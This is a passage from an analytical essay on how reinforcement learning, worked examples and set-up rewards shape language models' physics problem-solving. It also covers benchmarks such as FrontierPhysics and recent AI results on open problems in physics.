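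Qwen3-8B learned all ten of the cases it had solved more than 10% of the time before training, but only six of the 32 it had solved less than 0.5% of the time. The training method explains this difference. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and if all eight are wrong or all eight are right, none scores above the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸, which is about 4% for p = 0.5% and 57% for p = 10%.

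Worked examples helped the model learn cases that it had failed to learn from rewards alone. The researchers took 17 such cases, all of which the model had rarely solved before training, and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples before reinforcement learning. Each example was a program that the model had written when given the right formula. With two training runs per case, the model learned the case in 16 of the 26 runs with examples and in none of the eight without.

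The two kinds of training worked together. After copying one example, the model solved only 3% of these problems, but reinforcement learning raised that to 55%. With four examples, accuracy rose from 51% to 88%. Copying taught the model a solution that it could occasionally produce, and rewards made it produce that solution more reliably.

Stating the right formula in a sentence in the training data, instead of using it in a worked solution, had no clear benefit. Kuhn would have expected this, since he thought a law stated in words is nearly useless to someone who has never worked the problems. The comparison is limited, though, because models could usually apply the formula straight away when it was in the problem itself. With the formula included, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 23% to 97% on one group of 17 cases.

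These tests changed the numbers in the training examples but kept the wording, so the model may have learned a formula for one type of question. The researchers found no clear sign that the formulas it learned from worked examples helped with problems that were worded differently.

Practice also didn't teach the models to check when a formula applies. After training on answers alone, both Qwen models were slightly worse at stating whether the standard formula was valid, even in the cases they had learned to solve. They may have replaced the simple rule with a more general formula. For carbon dioxide, always using the logarithm is good physics and gets both problems right without checking the size of the increase. A correct pair of answers therefore doesn't show that the model checked whether the simple rule applied.

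When the researchers also rewarded correct judgements about validity, the models got much better at making them, including in cases they hadn't trained on. The difference was 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 55 for Qwen3.5-9B. So small models can learn to recognise when a formula applies, but a reward for final answers doesn't require them to do so.

On a separate set of 46 problems that rule out the standard method, training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 35% to 55%. Frontier models with reasoning switched on scored 97% to 99%, so the largest models seem to have already learned how to solve such problems.

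### Rewarding the set-up

If training on answers neglects the choice of principles, one remedy is to grade that choice directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a reward for this in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* after noticing what they call modelling drift, in which models alter the problem they are solving without saying so.

In one example, a spring launches a ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. The ball then slides down a quarter circle of radius R into an electric field. The model wrote that B is higher than A by R, although the rail is horizontal. This led to v² = −gR for the speed at the bottom, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The model then set the electric field to zero without rechecking the heights, which removed the contradiction but also removed part of the problem.

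The new reward has three parts:

- 40% for the set-up. The model first writes down the objects, conditions, laws and assumptions, and a program measures how far they agree with those in a reference solution.
- 40% for the derivation. Another program turns the model's steps into code and tests whether, for example, energy is conserved and the answer changes correctly when the inputs change.
- 20% for the final answer.

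A solution to problem A that uses the false law F = mv to get 5 m/s would now lose marks for the set-up, and probably for the derivation.

The researchers trained models on about 1,080 exam and competition problems and tested them on 120 others. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 30.0% to 32.8% with a reward based only on the answer, and to 47.9% with the new reward. In both cases, the model first trained on worked solutions. For the new reward, these solutions were rewritten to separate the set-up from the derivation. A model that trained on the same rewritten solutions but got its reward from an AI judge scored only 32.9%, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain.

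Some of the gain carried over to harder problems. On olympiad physics, models trained with the new reward scored 15.2%, compared with 6.2% for those trained with the answer-only reward. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the scores were 56.7% and 46.7%, a difference of three questions. The physics scores are still low, and higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the models altered fewer problems.

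The reward also affected the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. As the number of attempts per problem rose to 100, models trained on answers alone fell behind the untrained model. They had become more reliable on problems they could already solve, but their attempts had become less varied. Models trained with the new reward stayed ahead at every number of attempts. This fits the finding about formulas that a model never produces. When every attempt is wrong, an answer-only reward gives the model nothing to learn from, but marks for the set-up can still show which attempt was closest.

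*Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) uses a simpler version of the idea for small models. GPT-4o finds the first wrong step, and the reward is e/(n + 1), where e is the number of that step and n is the number of steps. A five-step solution that goes wrong at the second step gets a reward of 2/6, and one that goes wrong at the fifth gets 5/6. A mistake in the set-up usually comes early, so it lowers the reward the most.

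This kind of marking is closer to what a good teacher does with homework than a tick or a cross is. It also requires someone to supply a correct set-up for each problem, as well as the answer.

### What the models brought with them

All these physics experiments began with models already trained on enormous amounts of text. If rewards mainly strengthen solutions that a model can already produce, much of its ability to solve physics problems comes from that earlier training.

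In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of a large sample of pretraining documents had influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Some questions were factual, and others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For the mathematics questions, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed, and they often showed how to get a solution with a formula or computer code.

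This is evidence against the idea that models look up stored answers, and it suggests that worked solutions are useful for training. But a document that helps with every question about slopes may have taught the model a routine for slopes, which we would also expect if homework teaches only forms. The questions were easy, none was about physics, and the influential documents included code as well as worked mathematics. The study therefore doesn't show how much a physics textbook contributes, or whether its exercises contribute more than its explanations.

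### How far the gains carried

The five steps of transfer give a rough way to compare these experiments. Assigning an experiment to a step takes some judgement, because a set of olympiad or textbook problems contains both familiar exercises and new combinations.

| Step of transfer | What training achieved | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New numbers | Worked examples and rewards together taught a small model formulas that it had rarely used correctly and that rewards alone had not taught it (Ran and colleagues) | Strong, from a randomised experiment |
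| 2. New setting | Practice on 190 atmospheric science problems raised scores in neighbouring sciences by 19 points (Ran and colleagues); generated exercises raised scores on textbook problems by up to 5.6 points (Woodward and colleagues) | Good, though better programming or recall may explain part of the gain |
| 3. New combination | High accuracy on longer chains of arithmetic (Ye and colleagues); gains of 4 to 9 points on olympiad physics (Prabhudesai and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Strong for artificial arithmetic, modest for physics |
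| 4. Changed laws | Better play with new card values after reinforcement learning | Indirect, since nobody changed a law of physics |
| 5. Missing idealisation or data | Not tested | None |

The third row has the widest gap between arithmetic and physics. Ye and colleagues trained their network on hugely varied problems, while the physics models had a few thousand problems at most. The physics problems also required choosing which law to apply, which the arithmetic problems did not. Either difference could explain why the physics gains were smaller. Training a physics model on millions of filtered scenes, and testing it only on combinations left out of training, would help show which one matters more.

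The fourth row matters for interpreting the frontier models' results. Several of them made correct predictions in a world where F = mv, and GPT-6 Astra solved research problems with a changed law for electric charges. Those results show that some kind of training can teach a model to work with changed laws. To find out whether homework-style problems can do the same, researchers would have to test a model on exercises that obey a different law, both before and after training it on Newtonian exercises.

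## What textbook problems leave out

Most questions outside a classroom require the solver to find the data and decide what to ignore, but none of the training experiments tested a model on such problems. Suppose a driver brakes hard for a dog, and someone asks how far the car skidded. A textbook version might read: "A 1,200 kg car is moving at 20 m/s on a level road when its wheels lock. The coefficient of friction is 0.7. How far does it skid?" Friction removes all the kinetic energy, so μmgd = ½mv². The mass cancels, and with g = 10 m/s² the distance is v²/(2μg) = 400/14, or 29 m.

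Whoever wrote that version had already made several decisions that the original question leaves open.

| Decision | Homework version | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.7 | Perhaps 0.4 in the rain, which makes the skid 50 m |
| Speed | 20 m/s | The driver's guess; at 22 m/s the skid is 35 m |
| Air resistance | Not mentioned | About 160 N, against 8,400 N of friction, so it hardly matters |
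| Wheels | Locked | Anti-lock brakes keep them turning, so the car may barely skid |
| What to find | Length of the skid | Perhaps whether the driver could have stopped in time; one second of reaction time adds 20 m |

A student who can do the homework version in a minute may not think to ask whether the road was wet.

### Problems without the data

Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4) on 40 homework problems from an engineering physics course, all with real-world settings. If ChatGPT replied that it needed more information, the researchers told it to make reasonable assumptions. It solved 10 of the 16 problems that supplied all the data needed, but only 2 of the 24 that didn't.

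One of the 24 asks how strong a wall mount must be to stop children from tipping over a dresser by pulling on its drawers. The dresser would turn about its front bottom edge, so the solver has to compare torques about that edge. If a child of weight w hangs a distance a in front of that edge, and the dresser has weight W and depth D, a mount at height h must pull with a force of (wa − WD/2)/h. (This puts the dresser's weight in the middle, though open drawers would shift it forward.) Guessing the child's weight is easier than setting up this calculation.

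Of ChatGPT's 28 failures, 14 came from a wrong model of the physical situation. One problem was to estimate the force that each pile under the Millennium Tower in San Francisco must supply. The tower stands on a concrete slab on top of 950 piles, and the problem gave every figure needed except the density of concrete. ChatGPT left out the weight of the slab and the piles. At a typical density for concrete, and with a slab as wide as the building, the answer is about 171 tons per pile, of which the building accounts for 147. An error of 14% is tolerable for an estimate, so the marking may have been a little strict.

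GPT-4 failed differently from Chi's novices. It usually identified the relevant physics concepts, a step where students often get stuck, but it couldn't always work out which objects were resting on which.

This result is now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 also failed 6 of the 16 complete problems. The two groups of problems may also have differed in difficulty for other reasons. A better test would use matched pairs, like the two versions of the skid problem. Newer models can at least notice missing data, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the electron problem that lacked a distance and a speed, but choosing a sensible value is harder.

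### Data in a picture

Textbooks put some of their data in figures, which a solver has to read before starting on the physics. In Bralin and Rebello's test, o4-mini scored 96% on problems with text alone and 79% on problems with figures.

The gap varied widely by chapter. For motion along a straight line, accuracy was 100% on text problems and 46% on those with figures. In the first chapter on waves, it was 93% and 17%. For gravitation and oscillations, there was almost no gap. Each of these chapters had only 7 to 12 problems with figures, so the percentages are rough. But the model solved every text problem on straight-line motion, so its errors on the problems with figures are more likely to come from misreading graphs than from lacking the formulas.

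o4-mini is an old model by now, but Tufino and colleagues also found that misread drawings caused most of the errors in newer ones. Even a textbook figure is a simplified picture in which someone has already drawn the car as a box and labelled the forces. A photograph of the skid marks would leave more to the solver.

### The mistakes that remain

Ansari and colleagues' corrections left 462 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 of them in at least three of its four attempts, and some kinds of mistake recurred.

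Sometimes the model answered a related question instead of the one it was given. In quantum field theory, physicists represent a calculation as a set of diagrams and divide each diagram's contribution by a number called its symmetry factor. One question required the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then it added their reciprocals and answered about 0.09. Physicists usually need the reciprocals, so the model may have followed the usual procedure without checking which sum was required.

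The model also overlooked cases that a question allowed. One question included the claim that a certain system of electrons is superconducting, but explicitly allowed the electrons' rate of hopping between sites to be zero. Electrons that can't hop can't carry a current, so the claim is false in that case. The model accepted the claim in all four attempts.

The clearest example of using a valid result outside its conditions involves a projectile that explodes in flight. The explosion doesn't change the path of the centre of mass while all the pieces are in the air. The model applied this rule to the places where the fragments land, again in all four attempts. This works in the usual textbook version, where the pieces fly off horizontally and land together, so their average landing point is where the intact projectile would have landed.

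Suppose instead that a shell is 20 m up and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it splits into two equal pieces. The explosion throws one piece upwards and the other downwards, each at 15 m/s, and both keep their horizontal speed. An intact shell would fall for 2 s and land 20 m further on. The lower piece lands after 1 s, at 10 m, and the upper piece after 4 s, at 40 m. The average landing distance is 25 m, because the ground stops the lower piece while the upper one is still flying.

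These mistakes could be signs of pattern-matching or slips that any solver might make. The model's repeated failures on these questions are weak evidence either way, because Ansari and colleagues picked the questions for that reason. The model also made the same mistake each time, which is stronger evidence of pattern-matching, since careless slips would vary more. With the diagrams and the projectile, the mistake was to do what usually works, as we would expect from pattern-matching.

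But physicists do this too, as the Berkeley professors did with the pendulum bob. Forgetting that a hopping rate might be zero looks like an ordinary oversight. I would count the projectile as pattern-matching and leave the other two undecided. A simple follow-up would be to ask the model whether the fragments land at the same time. If it then corrected its answer, it knew the condition but had failed to check it.

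### When the method is missing too

Research problems don't come with a method. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turns 56 research projects into tasks for AI agents, with the help of the physicists who did the original work. Each agent gets a short brief, like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, that doesn't include a method. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose an approach, carry it out and write a paper. The original projects took about 270 days on average. To pass, an agent must get every checked number right and meet every essential requirement that the physicist set for the paper.

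Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27% of its attempts, though it got the numbers right in 46%. GPT-6 Astra passed 23% at its highest reasoning setting, although it had solved nearly all of the unpublished calculations in TheoPhysEval.

Physicists then read attempts Astra had made at a slightly lower setting to find out why it failed. Of 143 failed attempts, 48% showed a lack of rigour and 34% a lack of expert intuition, and some showed both. Astra rarely failed because of gaps in its knowledge of physics.

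One common failure of rigour was a check that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. An agent working on the skid might assume a dry road and get 29 m from energy conservation. It could then check this using forces, with a deceleration of μg = 7 m/s², and get 29 m again. Both answers would be wrong if it was raining. Failures of intuition included missing the main source of error in an experiment, and repeatedly adjusting the wrong setting while looking for a fault. An agent that considered air resistance but overlooked the wet road would make a similar mistake.

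The pass rates are probably somewhat too low. Nine of Astra's 168 attempts failed because of faults in the marking. The physicists' own papers scored 96% on average against the requirements, but they had written those requirements themselves, so this doesn't show how another expert would score. A good paper that used a different approach might lack a reference or an argument that the task's author considered essential.

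### Open problems

Ansari and colleagues also had agents attempt several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress in physics and fully solved none of the problems. The paper describes these trials in a few sentences, so they are much weaker evidence than the audit.

Chandra and colleagues suggest some reasons why agents haven't led a breakthrough in physics. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, found a good question about it, and turned that question into something they can calculate. If the problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, agents are bad at changing direction this way. When asked to propose problems, agents also tend to dwell on details that physicists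 find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit they can't quantify any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

The physicist Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity, similarly says that by the time he can start calculating, he may have done 95% of the work (*数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 2026).

The article's explanation is that physics often lacks a quick way to check an answer. In mathematics, the program Lean can check a proof line by line, so an AI can learn from thousands of checked attempts. But nobody can build a machine powerful enough to observe quantum effects of gravity directly. In November 2026, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI published a proposed quantum theory of gravity after months of work with Astra. Other physicists objected that it assumed some of the hardest steps or left them for later, and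 no program can settle that argument. The article's explanation fits what we know about reinforcement learning with checked answers, which can reward an answer only if someone can check it.

AI has still helped to solve open problems in physics this year. In July, Skuse (2026) reported in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* that Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had used Claude to settle a relation they had found ten years earlier in the physics of jamming, or how loose grains lock together. In August, a particle physicist half-joked in a blog post that AI only counts when it gets to his own field, and he titled his September post *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026).

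In November, Anthropic announced in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two problems connected with quantum gravity. One goes back to 1983, when Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that, above a critical temperature, a certain kind of imaginary universe filled with hot gas changes into one containing a black hole. According to 虎嗅网, physicists had known since 2003 which calculation would show whether the change is sudden in a related theory without gravity, but nobody had finished it because it was so laborious. Several copies of Claude worked through the calculation, checked one another's steps, and found that the change is sudden.

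The other problem was to find the largest possible mass for the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Claude found the exact limit by adapting a method used to study how tightly spheres can pack, and the result passed a check in Lean. Kuhn would have recognised this as seeing one problem as like another, though physicists already knew the two were related.

An OpenAI model also proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory underlies our account of the strong and weak nuclear forces. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and a Lean version passed the checker. Critics accept that it proves a weak kind of existence, but argue that this doesn't qualify under the rules of the problem's million-dollar prize. Many physicists were unmoved because experiments had confirmed the theory decades ago.

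These results go beyond the "turn-the-crank" problems in TheoPhysEval, since some of them solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. But people had already posed these problems and knew what would count as an answer.

### A separate skill or a closing gap

Choosing a question may be a separate skill that solving problems doesn't train. Physics World reports a debate in which Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called asking questions the essence of good physics and "100% our domain" so far. He argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists depart from it. Textbook problems supply the question, so a model could solve millions of them without having to decide what is worth asking.

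His claim about consensus seems too strong. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra identified errors in specialists' TheoPhysEval solutions instead of accepting the solutions as correct. That required some independence from the specialists, though only about calculations.

The other reading is that the gap is real but closing. Ginsberg was replying to the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who thinks the models' abilities are growing exponentially. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, Schwartz still describes theoretical physics as more nebulous than mathematics and more dependent on intuition and on choosing the right approximations. But scores on open-ended work are rising fast. On FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5% of its attempts and its successor Opus 5.5 passed 27.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1%, and GPT-6.1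 Sol passed 19.6%.

I find the second reading more convincing for choosing a method, because FrontierPhysics measures that. It doesn't measure the choice of a question, since each brief already contains one. For choosing questions, we have only physicists' impressions, and impressions of AI go out of date quickly. Researchers could collect research proposals from agents and physicists, hide who wrote them, and ask specialists which they would want to work on.

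Even if the gap closes, training on textbook problems may not be the reason. Lu and colleagues argue that better prompts can't give agents physical intuition and that agents need training designed for physics. That training should include more open-ended research tasks, according to You and colleagues. If developers already use such tasks, the rising scores may come from practice at research rather than from textbook exercises.
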